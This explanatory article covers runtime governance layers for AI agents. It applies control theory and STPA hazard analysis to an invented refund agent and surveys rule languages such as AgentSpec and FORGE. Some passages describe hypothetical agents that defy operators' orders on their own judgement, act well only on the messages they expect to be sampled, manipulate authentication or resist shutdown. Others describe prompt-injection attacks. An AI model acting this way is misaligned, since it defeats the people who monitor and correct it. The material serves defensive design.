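# Runtime governance of AI agents: what the supervising controller needs in order to act safely

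## The control loop around an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), a system that generates text from text, to carry out tasks in other software. The model reads an instruction, plans some steps and requests each action through a tool call, in which it writes the name of a function and the values to give it. A surrounding program then runs the function, which may make a payment, query a database or send an e-mail, and returns the result to the model. Because the model only writes the request and other software acts on it, a check can be placed between the two.

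*ProbGuard* (2025), a proposal for monitoring agents as they run, describes an agent as a stochastic transition system. In each state the agent takes an action, and the agent and its environment together move to a new state. The choice of action follows a probability distribution that depends on the history so far. This distribution is implicit in the model and not written down anywhere, whereas ordinary software follows a path that a programmer wrote. The same customer complaint can therefore lead to a refusal one day and a refund the next, and a reviewer cannot read the code and list what the agent will do.

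A runtime governance layer ("the layer" from here on) consists of software and the people behind it. It checks an agent's actions while the agent runs and can allow, change, delay, refuse or stop them. It sits outside the model, between the proposed action and its execution. Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, call this place the execution boundary. Their layer intercepts the price offers, refunds and payments that an agent proposes and checks them against role, policy and economic constraints. It then approves, revises or blocks each action, or escalates it to a person for a decision, without changing the LLM. Across several LLMs, their layer cut observed unsafe executions from 88% to 0% and raised valid successes from 12% to 96%, though the 0% applies only to the cases they tested. Jin (2026), in *Agentao*, also separates proposed actions from authorised execution,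 in a program for running agents on local machines, and claims no formal safety guarantee for it.

### Training, prompts, permissions and logs

Developers can also influence an agent through training and prompt instructions, but neither is a control layer. Training changes what the model tends to propose before anyone deploys it. Instructions in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with its task, do something similar at the moment of use. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that neither amounts to enforcement because an instruction shifts the probabilities over what the agent will do, but nothing in the prompt stops the agent if it proposes the forbidden action anyway.

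There is still a case for keeping some governance inside the agent's reasoning. *Think Before You Act* (2026) points out that policy engines outside the agent rely on fixed code, whereas a model can reason about what a norm requires. Rule-writers will not foresee every case, and a model that has read the policy may handle some of the unforeseen ones sensibly. This is an argument for using both, since good instructions reduce the number of bad proposals and the external layer deals with the rest.

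The key question is whether the agent can proceed without the check. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* distinguishes voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the checker itself and may skip the call, from enforced compliance, where no action executes without passing through the checker. An auditor can run a crude test by deleting the line in the prompt that tells the agent to consult the checker and seeing whether the checker still receives every request.

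Permissions can block an action, but they are usually based only on who requests it and what type of action it is. They can control whether an agent may issue refunds at all, but cannot express a rule that depends on earlier steps, such as a ban on refunding the same order twice.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a governance layer for robots. It uses a distinction from older research on multi-agent systems between regimentation, which blocks a forbidden action before it happens, and sanctioning, which penalises the action afterwards. A log alone supports only sanctioning, because it records actions after they happen. It becomes part of the governance layer when a person or a program reads it soon enough to change what the agent does next.

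### The parts of the loop

Control engineering had a vocabulary for this arrangement long before LLMs existed. *The CASE Framework* (2026) traces it from the servomechanisms of Norbert Wiener's era through Rudolf Kalman's formal work on observability (whether an observer can work out a system's state from its outputs) and controllability (whether inputs can move the system to a desired state). Researchers began applying these ideas to LLM agents only recently.

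The safety engineer Nancy Leveson treats accidents as failures of control. In the control loop she describes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), a controller issues control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. The feedback updates the controller's process model, which is what the controller takes to be true of the process, including its present state and how it will respond. The controller uses this model to make decisions. A thermostat's process model is little more than the current temperature and the target. When the current temperature is below the target, the thermostat turns the heating on. As the room warms, sensor readings update the stored temperature, and the thermostat turns the heating off when it reaches the target.

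For an AI agent, the layer is the controller, and the controlled process is the agent together with the systems its tools reach, which must be included because the harm happens there. The agent proposes a tool call. The layer checks the proposal against its constraints, using its process model to fill in whatever the proposal leaves out, and issues a control action: allow, revise, refuse, escalate, pause, revoke or stop. The tool then runs or does not, and the layer uses the outcome to update its process model before the next proposal.

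The agent may learn the outcome too, and a refusal that comes with a reason changes what it proposes next. According to *The CASE Framework*, research on guardrails (filters around a model) has converged on designs that feed the guardrail's response back into the agent's planning, and these outperform filters that only allow or block.

Control loops also nest inside one another. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) maps the control structure around a coding agent inside a company. The agent is a controller because it changes the codebase, and also a controlled process because engineers direct it. A supervising layer is also both, since it controls the agent under constraints written by people who thereby control the layer.

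A gate in front of the tools would be simpler than a loop, but it can't catch an action that was acceptable when approved and became unsafe later. Qin and colleagues compared their robot governance layer with five alternatives in 1,000 randomised simulation trials. Checking actions before execution worked equally well in all the systems that had some form of governance, but only their layer kept monitoring after approval. It had a runtime detection rate of 61.3%, against 0% for the others, and when conditions drifted during a run, it cut unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2%. These results come from a simulated robot and may not carry over to a system such as a shop's payment system.

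### Four conditions, and time

Leveson lists four necessary conditions for controlling a process. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, credits them to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. Each requires the builder of a layer to supply something.

The goal condition requires the controller to have a goal. In Leveson's account of safety, the goals are constraints, which are stated limits on behaviour that the controller must keep the system within. She separates these from the system's mission. For example, a chemical plant's mission is to make chemicals, and not poisoning the neighbours is a constraint on how it does so. The layer's goal therefore differs from the agent's. An agent that settles every complaint by handing out money may be doing its assigned job very well while breaking a constraint that the layer should enforce.

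Under the action condition, the controller must be able to affect the state of the system. Thomas restates this as having "appropriate authority", which is useful where people and organisations are part of the loop, because authority covers both the technical power to carry out a control action and the organisational right to do it. An engineer who can revoke an agent's credentials but needs a director's signature first has only the technical power.

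The model condition requires the controller to have a process model, and the good regulator theorem is a formal version of this requirement. According to Leveson, the model must contain the required relationships among the system's variables, their current values, and the ways the process can change state. A list of forbidden actions, however long, cannot serve as a process model because it does not contain the variables' current values.

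Last, the observability condition requires that the controller be able to determine the state of the system, which it does through feedback. Leveson calls it a basic principle of system theory that a control system performs no better than its measuring channel. If the agent's own report is the only evidence of a payment, the controller can be no more reliable than that report.

None of the four mentions time. Decisions must be timely because every real loop has lags, and Leveson distinguishes three kinds.

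- Dead time is the delay before an actuator, the part that carries out commands, responds to one. An operator presses "pause", but the program running the agent looks for the signal only between tool calls, so the current call goes through.
- A time constant is the delay in the process's own response. The layer reverses a payment, and the bank takes days to return the money.
- Feedback delay arises because sensors obtain values only at intervals. If the payment system publishes its totals in batches, the layer always works from a figure that is somewhat old.

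The loop delay is the sum of such lags, from an event in the process until the controller's response takes effect. With dead time and time constants, the controller has to predict what will be needed, because it must act before the need arises. With feedback delay, it must estimate whether its previous action has taken effect yet, or it may repeat an action that has already worked. Leveson also notes that a common response is to delegate decisions to a lower level that gets its information sooner.

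People also add delays to the control loop. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes a "procedural delay", in which the controller correctly identifies the need to act, but the organisation's decision procedure takes so long that the action no longer helps. A control action can be unsafe because it is missing, wrong, mistimed, or applied for too long or too short a time, and a procedural delay makes a correct action mistimed.

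### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, went silent as planned for its descent, and never made contact again. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, identifies the probable cause as software that shut down the descent engines too early. The spacecraft sent no data during the descent, so the board could not rule out other causes, though it saw "little doubt" about this one.

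The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander could tip over. Each leg therefore carried a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The software read the sensors 100 times a second and counted two touchdown readings in a row from any one leg as a landing.

The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute. Engineers knew from tests that the jolt could set off a sensor for a few hundredths of a second. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always filled two consecutive readings, and the software then stored the value "true" for touchdown on that leg. It had no instruction to clear the value afterwards. At 40 metres the radar enabled the engine cut-off. The software checked the sensors and passed them as healthy because they now correctly showed no contact, but the stored value was still "true". A healthy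 sensor, a recorded touchdown and an enabled cut-off met the conditions for shutdown, and the lander would have fallen the remaining distance and hit the surface at about 22 metres per second.

Thomas maps the case onto the control loop: false feedback led to a false process model (here a single stored value), which led to an unsafe command. Leveson stresses that no component failed, since the sensors produced the noise that engineers expected and the software followed its specification. JPL also finds a broken constraint further back. The system requirements prohibited any use of the touchdown data above a set height, but that requirement never reached the software requirements and did not specify what it was meant to guard against. The programmers therefore had no reason to clear the value, nor the testers to check that they had.

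At the moment of shutdown, the live feedback was correct, but the software acted on an older reading it had stored. A better sensor at 40 metres would therefore not have changed the outcome. The later Mars 2001 lander corrected the fault with a line of code that resets the stored value.

The other parts of the loop worked properly. The software had full authority over the engines and could act within milliseconds, so it acted on the false value without delay.

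### The refund agent

An invented example will serve to work through the requirements one at a time. A shop runs a support agent with three tools: read_order, issue_refund and send_email. The agent may refund up to $100 per order without a person's approval. The shop, the agent and the figure are all made up. The shop's layer needs something under every requirement:

| Requirement | What the refund agent's layer needs |
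|---|---|
| Constraints | A checkable rule that refunds on one order may not exceed $100 unless a person has approved them |
| Process model | A current record of what the shop has already refunded on each order, and of what a new call to issue_refund would add |
| Feedback | Confirmation from the payment system of what it actually paid, independent of the agent's account |
| Timeliness | A decision before the money leaves, with an allowance for payments that the record does not show yet |
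| Authority | Control of the only route to issue_refund, and the shop's permission to refuse a refund or suspend the agent |

All of the requirements are necessary. Suppose that the rule is exact and every payment must go through the layer, but confirmations from the payment system arrive late. Two requests for the same order come in close together, each under the limit but together over it. The layer approves the first, and because the record does not yet show that payment when the second request arrives, it approves the second too. Making the layer faster or giving it more authority would not prevent this, because it would still lack the information it needs to block the second request.

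Designers can partly trade one requirement against another. The shop could compensate for slow feedback by deciding more slowly, holding any second request on an order until the first payment has cleared. This works only because the confirmation eventually arrives. Without it, the layer would have to either hold the request forever or release it without knowing whether the first payment had cleared.

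## Finding the decisions that could cause harm

The refund agent's layer let through two refunds that together exceeded the limit. Nothing was broken, but the layer decided before it had the information it needed. Builders can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for such decisions before they cost money. STPA starts with the harm people want to avoid and works back to the decisions that could cause it. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the procedure into four steps: naming the losses and hazards, drawing the control structure, listing the unsafe control actions, and tracing the scenarios that could cause those actions.

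### Accidents in which nothing fails

Older methods look for parts that fail. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Failure mode and effects analysis examines how each component might fail and what would follow. Both methods suit machinery whose parts behave the same way together as they do alone, and whose failures are random enough for an engineer to assign them probabilities.

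Leveson and Thomas argue that systems full of software no longer fit this description, and they cite accidents as evidence. In one, a car rental company in Washington state fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The region depends on ferries that carry parked cars with their engines off. The device disabled the cars on board, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device and the ferries both worked as their makers intended, so a search for broken components would have found nothing.

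They also state that in every comparison with the older methods, STPA found all the scenarios that those methods found and many more, at a lower cost. This strong claim comes from the method's developers, who cite presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops as support. The reasoning behind it is more convincing than the claim itself. LLM agents do behave randomly, but their behaviour changes with the prompt, the task and each model update, so nobody can assign an agent a failure rate the way an engineer can for a valve. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* adds that fault trees need an identifiable triggering event, and people may lose control of an AI system gradually, without one.

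### Losses, hazards and the control structure

A loss is harm to something a stakeholder values. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. This distinction keeps the analysis on what the designers can influence. The engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind or move the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard.

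For the invented shop, whose details and figures are all made up, two losses will do: the shop pays money that it does not owe, or a customer never receives money that the shop does owe. Three hazards lead to them:

- H1: Refunds on one order exceed $100 and no person has approved them.
- H2: A customer is owed a refund, and neither the agent nor a person is handling the case.
- H3: The shop's record of refunds differs from what the payment system has paid.

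The shop can't control whether a customer lies about a broken parcel, so lying is an outside condition. "The agent invents an order number" is a possible cause of H1 or H3, so it doesn't belong on the list of hazards either. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who write causes into the hazards restrict their search too early and overlook less obvious causes. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because it doesn't specify the unsafe condition, and against listing more than about ten hazards.

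A hazard can be restated as a constraint that forbids it. For H1, that constraint is the shop's $100 rule. Another constraint applies if prevention fails. If the shop has overpaid on an order, it must detect this and pay nothing more on that order. For each hazard, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* also includes a constraint on how to recover after the loss.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram with controllers above the things they control. Downward arrows show control actions and upward arrows show feedback. In the shop's diagram, a support manager is at the top and sets the limit, approves larger refunds and restarts the agent after a stop. The layer is below the manager, and its control actions include the decisions "allow refund" and "stop agent". The agent is below the layer, and the order records and payment system that its tools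 reach are at the bottom. An arrow shows only that one part can send something to another, not that the receiver obeys or that the message is true, so this kind of diagram suits a system that includes an LLM.

Builders can use each controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. Leveson and Thomas show this with aircraft brakes. A control unit has to pulse the brakes when the aircraft skids, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect skidding. The shop's layer has to keep the refunds on each order within the limit, so it needs confirmations from the payment system to track what the shop has paid and what it has allowed but not yet paid.

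The drawing alone can expose faults. A controller may have a command but lack the information to use it well, or receive information it cannot act on. Two controllers may be able to send conflicting commands to the same part. In the shop, for example, a second manager might be able to restart the agent without seeing why the layer had stopped it.

### Four ways for a decision to be unsafe

The third step is to identify when each control action in the diagram would lead to a hazard. This can happen in four ways: the controller fails to give the action when it is needed; gives it when it would cause harm; gives it too early, too late or out of order; or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Whether an action is unsafe depends on the context, so each entry has to state that context. The table shows this for two of the layer's decisions, with one requirement derived from each row.

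| Decision | Type | When it leads to a hazard | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow refund | Not given | The layer refuses a refund that the shop owes, and nobody takes up the case (H2) | The layer must pass every refused request to a named person |
| Allow refund | Given | The refund takes the order's total past $100 without a person's approval (H1) | The layer must compare the order's total, and not only the new request, with the limit |
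| Allow refund | Wrong time | The layer allows a refund before it knows what became of an earlier one on the same order (H1) | The layer must count an allowed refund as paid until the payment system reports that it failed |
| Allow refund | Wrong duration | The permission stays valid after the payment, and a repeated call uses it again (H1) | Each permission must cover one payment and then lapse |
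| Stop agent | Not given | Confirmations stop arriving, and the agent goes on making refunds (H3) | The layer must stop the agent when confirmations have been missing for longer than a set time |
| Stop agent | Given | The layer stops the agent on a false alarm, and its customers get no answer (H2) | Every stop must hand the agent's open cases to a person |
| Stop agent | Wrong time | The stop comes after the layer has allowed a wrong refund, and the payment still goes out (H1) | A stop must also cancel refunds that the payment system has not yet made |
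| Stop agent | Wrong duration | The agent restarts before anyone has checked which payments went through (H3) | The agent may restart only after a person has matched the record to the payments |

Two of the rows are easy to miss if "safe" is taken to mean "strict". A layer that refuses everything never breaks the $100 rule, but it leaves customers unpaid, as does a layer that stops the agent needlessly. The procedure requires listing both overly lenient and overly strict decisions. It does not determine how readily the layer should stop the agent, and the fifth and sixth rows support opposite answers.

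The duration rows can apply to approvals, even though an approval looks like a single event and Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply this type only to continuous actions, such as braking. In software, an approval is often a stored permission that persists until something cancels it, much like the touchdown reading that the Mars Polar Lander kept.

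### Tracing the causes

Step four asks how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a hazard could arise even when the controller decides correctly. Thomas has organised the search into four questions. Asked about H1, an order refunded past $100 without approval, they produce four quite different stories, all invented:

- Could the layer decide wrongly with correct information? Its rule compares each request with $100 and never adds the requests up.
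- Could bad information mislead it? The shop sent the order in two parcels with two reference numbers, and the layer's record shows two orders.
- Could a correct decision fail to take effect? The layer refuses the refund, but the agent still holds an old payment key and calls the payment system directly.
- Could the decision arrive and the process respond in an unexpected way? The layer allows one refund of $60. The payment system times out, tries again by itself and pays $60 twice.

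The overpayment looks much the same in the accounts each time, but the repair depends on the cause. The shop would have to rewrite the rule, join the two records, withdraw the key, or give each refund an identifier so the payment system can detect a repeat. A team that investigated only the agent's behaviour might make none of these changes.

The lists grow fast. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, seven control actions gave 22 unsafe control actions and about 250 scenarios. The analysts had an LLM draft the scenarios and found the full set too detailed to use, so they had another instance group them into 35 general patterns. Several of these apply to almost any agent. In one, a shutdown command works only if the agent cooperates. In another, the controller stops the agent, but processes the agent started keep running.

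### Where in the loop the fault lies

Thomas's questions do not mention AI. Barrett and colleagues add prompts that do, in a table the analyst can consult during the last two steps. Each row lists, from effect to cause, a hazard, the control action involved, how that action was unsafe, the part of the loop at fault, and the AI characteristic behind the fault, such as deception or an inscrutable decision process. The analyst works through the parts of the loop one at a time.

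- The control algorithm is the controller's way of choosing actions. It may be wrong from the start, go out of date as the AI changes, or run too slowly to keep up. People may also know that they should take a system offline and refuse because their business depends on it.
- The process model may credit the AI with less ability than it has, so that the safeguards are too weak, or with more, so that people rely on it for work it cannot do. It may also miss a change in behaviour after an update or after conditions of use have shifted.
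- The controlled process contains the AI, which may ignore a control action because it gives its goals a different priority from the one intended, or because it pursues other goals altogether.
- Actuators carry out the controller's commands. For an AI system, they include changes to its prompt, new safeguards and an emergency shutdown. One scenario has the AI manipulate the authentication check so that a genuine command appears to come from an impostor.
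- Sensors supply the feedback, which may be incomplete, wrong or deliberately false.
- Delays can affect commands as well as feedback. Networks cause some of them, and so do teams of people who have to approve and install an update.

Barrett and colleagues apply the table to an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chat messages and flags planned bombings. Human controllers check samples of what the agent did and did not flag, and can adjust the terms it looks for.

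In one entry, which concerns the controlled process, the controllers order the agent to flag a certain term every time it appears. The agent learns that this would overwhelm the people who screen the flags with false alarms, so it does not comply. The controllers see a disobedient agent and force the change through, which makes a real threat more likely to be missed. The agent was right about the hazard, but the controllers had no feedback that would have let them see this.

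The other entry concerns the sensor. The agent has information on how the controllers pick their samples. It behaves well on the messages it expects them to check and disregards their instructions on the rest. The samples look good, so nobody corrects it. The example is hypothetical, but a builder can still guard against this by keeping the sampling plan out of the agent's reach.

Barrett and colleagues limit their framework to a human controller supervising a system that contains an AI, while that system is in operation, and they leave automated controllers for later work. This gap matters for runtime governance because much of a runtime governance layer is an automated controller. Its builder can reuse the framework's six headings but has to supply the software faults, such as a rule that never totals the requests it receives. Reluctance to shut down a profitable system applies only to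 the people behind the software.

### A coding agent inside an AI company

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies STPA to a much larger case, a frontier AI company that uses its own coding agent on its own software. The analysts constructed a generic company from what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published about their safety practices, laws such as California's SB 53, and research on controlling AI systems, and filled the remaining gaps with assumptions. They gave it a respectable set of defences: automated monitoring, human review before code enters shared software, restricted environments for at least some agents, and a person's approval for most commands outside a permitted list. They then looked for what could still go wrong with these defences in place.

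The analysts used three methods, each for a different question. They used System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to check whether a planned control structure was complete. They first built the structure only from published frameworks and enacted law, recording a gap wherever these named no controller or no feedback. They then compared the plan with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. Next, they used STPA to identify how the controllers in such a structure could act unsafely. They used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to examine whether harm could build up from ordinary variation in people's work even when every control operates as designed.

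The STPA control structure has three controllers over a codebase. A safety and security team can stop the agent or replace its output with a more trusted model's answer. A software engineer can also stop the agent, instruct it by chat and change its permissions. The third controller is the agent itself. Including it adds unsafe actions that a list of the humans' decisions would leave out, such as writing code after the engineer has cancelled the task.

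Few of the eight hazards involve a badly behaved model. For example, automated components alone might filter the monitoring data before it reaches a human, or the system under evaluation might influence the criteria for evaluating it. Either could happen with a well-behaved agent, and testing the model by itself would reveal neither. The three methods also found different problems. STECA found control actions with no controller named in the public record, STPA found a stop command that arrives after the damage, and FRAM found safeguards that drift over months of normal use.

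### The layer is also a system to analyse

A runtime governance layer can make unsafe decisions too, and so can the people who configure it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem in a tool that uses an LLM to carry out STPA. Engineers had begun to trust such tools to analyse brakes and infusion pumps, but nobody had analysed the tools. The paper therefore treats the tool as the system to be analysed. Its controllers are the LLM, the checks on the LLM's output, a component that compares several models' answers, a gate that blocks the distribution of faulty reports, and the engineer on call.

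Tetteh and colleagues went through the four types of unsafe control action and found hazards that mostly concern how the tool is run, rather than physical parts such as brakes or pumps. The tool might call the LLM without logging the call, or someone might change the tool's governing instructions between two runs. A report might go out while the checks still showed errors, or a tampered description of the target system might steer the analysis. The team derived eight governance principles from these hazards, covering areas such as an audit log, a fixed model version, fixed instructions, blocked export and resistance to hostile input. They tied each principle to the place in the code that enforces it.

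They repeated the exercise on a tool that reviews code changes and decides whether each may be merged. The tool resembles a runtime governance layer because it sits between a proposal and its execution. Its description listed only its controllers and their actions, and did not mention logs, model versions or hostile input. Together, two strong models again produced all eight principles, including a rule to treat every outside code change as untrusted data.

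The models' instructions already contained the eight principles, which weakens that result, but two checks make it more credible. With the same instructions, analyses of a car's emergency braking system produced almost no matches, so the models were not just repeating what they had read. And when a weaker pair of models analysed the original tool without any of the principles in their instructions, they still found an average of between four and five of the eight over three runs. However, the matches were counted by keyword search, and no human experts have scored the same analyses.

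The shop can do the same by moving up one level in its diagram. The manager's action "raise the limit" has its own four rows. The manager might raise the limit for a sale and forget to lower it afterwards, which is the wrong duration. The manager might also raise it while requests are waiting, so that the layer checks some of them against a limit not meant for them. If the layer uses an LLM to read customers' messages, a message could contain text written to steer the layer's decision.

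### How far to trust the results

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* acknowledges that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. Experiments by Tetteh and colleagues suggest how large the differences can be, at least between LLMs. Four models analysed the same tool under the same instructions and settings and produced between 48 and 248 unsafe control actions. The tool creates one entry for every combination of controller, action and type, so the spread comes from how finely each model divided the control structure.

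The defence of STPA is that every qualitative safety method relies on judgement, and STPA lets reviewers inspect those judgements. Each requirement traces back through an unsafe control action and a hazard to a loss, so a reviewer can see where an analyst made a mistake. This is a fair defence of the entries on the list, but reviewers cannot trace an action that nobody drew. Barrett and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis technique can guarantee finding every hazard. Given where the models diverged, a team would do well to have two people draw the control structure separately and compare their drawings before continuing.

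STPA also gives no probabilities, so it offers little help to a builder who has eight requirements and time for only three. Leveson and Thomas rank results by loss, since every result traces back to one. The analysts of the generic AI company refused to rank at all, arguing that catastrophic loss of control has no historical rate, that there is no agreed way to break the path to it into measurable steps, and that invented numbers would give a false impression of rigour. This argument is persuasive for rare catastrophes, but much less so for a shop that handles refunds every day. After a few months, the shop can measure from its own logs how often confirmations arrive late and use those frequencies to rank the scenarios that STPA has found.

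The last objection applies especially to the generic company. Public documents describe how a company intends to work, while FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work. A company may let a control promised in its framework lapse, or have controls that no document mentions. The analysts accept this and present their hazards as unconfirmed candidates. They reply that the public record gave them more to work with than they had expected, and that gaps in it are worth reporting because outsiders cannot verify a control that nobody describes. They add that a company could run the same procedure on its own operational data. The shop has such data, so it can draw its control structure from the live configuration, starting with a list of every key that can reach the payment system, and then compare the drawing with its written policy.

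## Writing constraints that can be checked

The hazard analysis gave the shop requirements in English, such as "the layer must compare the order's total, and not only the new request, with the limit". A program cannot evaluate that sentence. Someone has to decide which tool call it applies to, which values the program reads, how it compares them and what happens when the comparison fails. Mistakes in this translation matter because the program will enforce the rule as coded, even where it differs from the intended policy.

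### Which rules belong at runtime

Many rules in a company's policy should never become runtime checks. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes a method for deciding which ones should. Standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, set out aims and responsibilities but contain no rule that a controller could use to block a purchase order. An organisation can therefore follow such a standard and still run an agent with no working checks.

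Koch's method rewrites each aim as a tuple of seven parts, κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩. For the invented shop's refund rule, the parts are:

| Part | Meaning | The refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| a | Who acts | The support agent |
| x | The type of action | Issuing a refund |
| r | What the rule protects | The shop's money |
| φ | The condition | Refunds on the order, including this one, total at most $100, or a person has approved this one |
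| δ | The decision | Allow if the condition holds, otherwise escalate |
| ε | The evidence | A log entry with the total, the decision and any approval |
| o | The owner | The support manager |

Writers can quickly spot a rule that is not ready by trying to fill in its parts. For example, "The agent must treat customers fairly" has an owner and perhaps some evidence, but nobody can write its φ.

The method then scores how well a rule suits runtime enforcement. A rule scores higher if it is precise, prevents harm that is hard to undo, takes little social or ethical judgement to apply, and leaves a clear record. It also scores higher if the program can observe everything it needs before the action. Koch tries the method on an imaginary agent that buys supplies for a company. "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" scores high, as does a requirement for human approval above €5,000.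 "Supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable, and contestable" scores low, so Koch leaves it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review.

The shop's rules divide in a similar way. The layer should check the $100 limit at runtime. If the agent must never see staff payroll, the shop should not give it a tool that reads payroll, and then the layer has nothing to check. Matching the record to the payments before the agent restarts is a job for a person, but the layer can block the restart until that person signs off.

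Koch presents the criteria as heuristics and has not tested the method on a deployed agent. Koch also warns that a check can narrow a broad requirement into a misleading one, a danger that applies to every system below. For example, a program could easily verify that every supplier receives the same number of orders, but equal orders would not make the ranking fair.

### Four forms of constraint

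Rules that suit runtime enforcement differ in what the checker has to know. Four forms cover most of what an agent's layer needs, with examples here from the invented shop:

| Form | Example | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on one call | A single refund may not exceed $100 | The tool's name and the values in the call |
| Limit on the order of calls | The agent must call read_order on an order before issue_refund | A record of earlier calls |
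| Limit on where data may flow | An e-mail to one customer may not contain another customer's order details | The origin of the data in the e-mail |
| Limit on a running total | Refunds on one order may not total more than $100 without approval | A stored sum for each order |

Choosing the wrong form leaves a gap that no amount of careful enforcement will close. Suppose a customer complains about four items in one order, and the agent issues four refunds of $90. Every call passes a $100 per-call limit, and the shop pays $360. This is the per-call rule in pseudocode:

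```
before issue_refund(order, amount):
    if amount > 100 and no person has approved this refund:
        escalate
    else:
        allow
```

The policy limits the sum, so the check must too:

```
before issue_refund(order, amount):
    total = paid(order) + allowed_but_unpaid(order) + amount
    if amount > 0 and total is known and total <= 100:
        allow
    else if a person has approved this refund:
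        allow
    else:
        escalate
```

With the second rule, the first request brings the total to $90 and goes through. The next would bring it to $180, so the layer passes it to a person, and it does the same with the remaining two unless someone has approved them. Lowering the per-call limit would not have the same effect, since the agent could still reach $360 by making more calls. The test for a positive amount is needed because a negative refund would reduce the total and make room for another refund.

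*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. Yu and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads (prompt injection). In a simulated bank, one attack told the agent to send money in several payments. The checks stopped every payment to the attacker's account because it was unknown. But in one run the agent sent four payments of $10,000 to someone already in the customer's transaction history, although the customer had only asked a question. The policy permitted payments to known recipients and set no limit on the total. Yu and colleagues suggest requiring a customer request for each particular payment. A limit on the total would not have prevented the first payment but could have stopped the later ones.

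### Languages for writing the rules

A team could write each check as ordinary code inside the agent's program, but the rules would then be hard to find, review or reuse. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, offer a small language for them. A rule names a trigger, which is an event such as an attempted bank transfer, followed by one or more predicates, which are conditions that come out true or false. If all the predicates are true when the event occurs, the rule applies its enforcement. It can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a set action or have the LLM reconsider its plan. The shop's rule would look roughly like this:

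```
rule @refund_total
trigger issue_refund
check !order_total_within_limit
enforce invoke_action(ask_manager)
end
```

This is easy to read, but it doesn't show how `order_total_within_limit` checks the total. Someone still has to write that predicate as a function, and if it compares only the latest amount with $100, the split refunds go through even though the name suggests that the total was checked. The language's built-in option of enforcing a rule by asking the user for approval suits a personal assistant, but in a shop the user is the customer, who should not approve their own refund.

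Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. They gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions from the RedCode-Exec test set, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts. The paper's headline figure of over 90% fits these counts if one leaves out two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the flaw. On inspection, the researchers let 58 of the flagged programs through as harmless.

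The household robot test used hazards from SafeAgentBench, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With the rules on, the robot carried out no hazardous task in any of ten categories, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The rules also kept a self-driving system within the law in all eight driving scenarios tested. In each case, people wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test. The results therefore show that the language can express useful rules, but they provide much less evidence about how the rules handle risks their writers did not foresee.

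A predicate in this language can look back over the agent's steps, but its author has to program whatever tracing the rule needs. That becomes awkward when the question is whether a secret from one file influenced an e-mail several steps later. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE around such questions. It records messages, tool calls and tool results as points in a graph, and draws an arrow from each event to any later event that may depend on it. The rules are in Datalog, a database language in which a rule derives new facts from known ones. One of their examples reads:

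```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The monitor blocks action *a* if it sends something outside the organisation, depends on untrusted input and carries secret data. Two further pairs of rules pass the "tainted" and "secret" marks along the arrows. If an agent reads a vendor's document and an internal file and then writes an e-mail, the e-mail inherits both marks, however many steps separate them. The graph is conservative because it treats each message from the LLM as depending on the entire history the model received. Extra arrows may block harmless actions, but a missing arrow could let a leak through.

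The same graph can enforce the order of calls. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a multi-agent system that assesses drug side effects. An agent needed a supervisor's approval before reading drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration, and approval from an earlier session did not count. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorised accesses in 15 trials. With FORGE, they made none and still reached the correct answer in all 15 trials.

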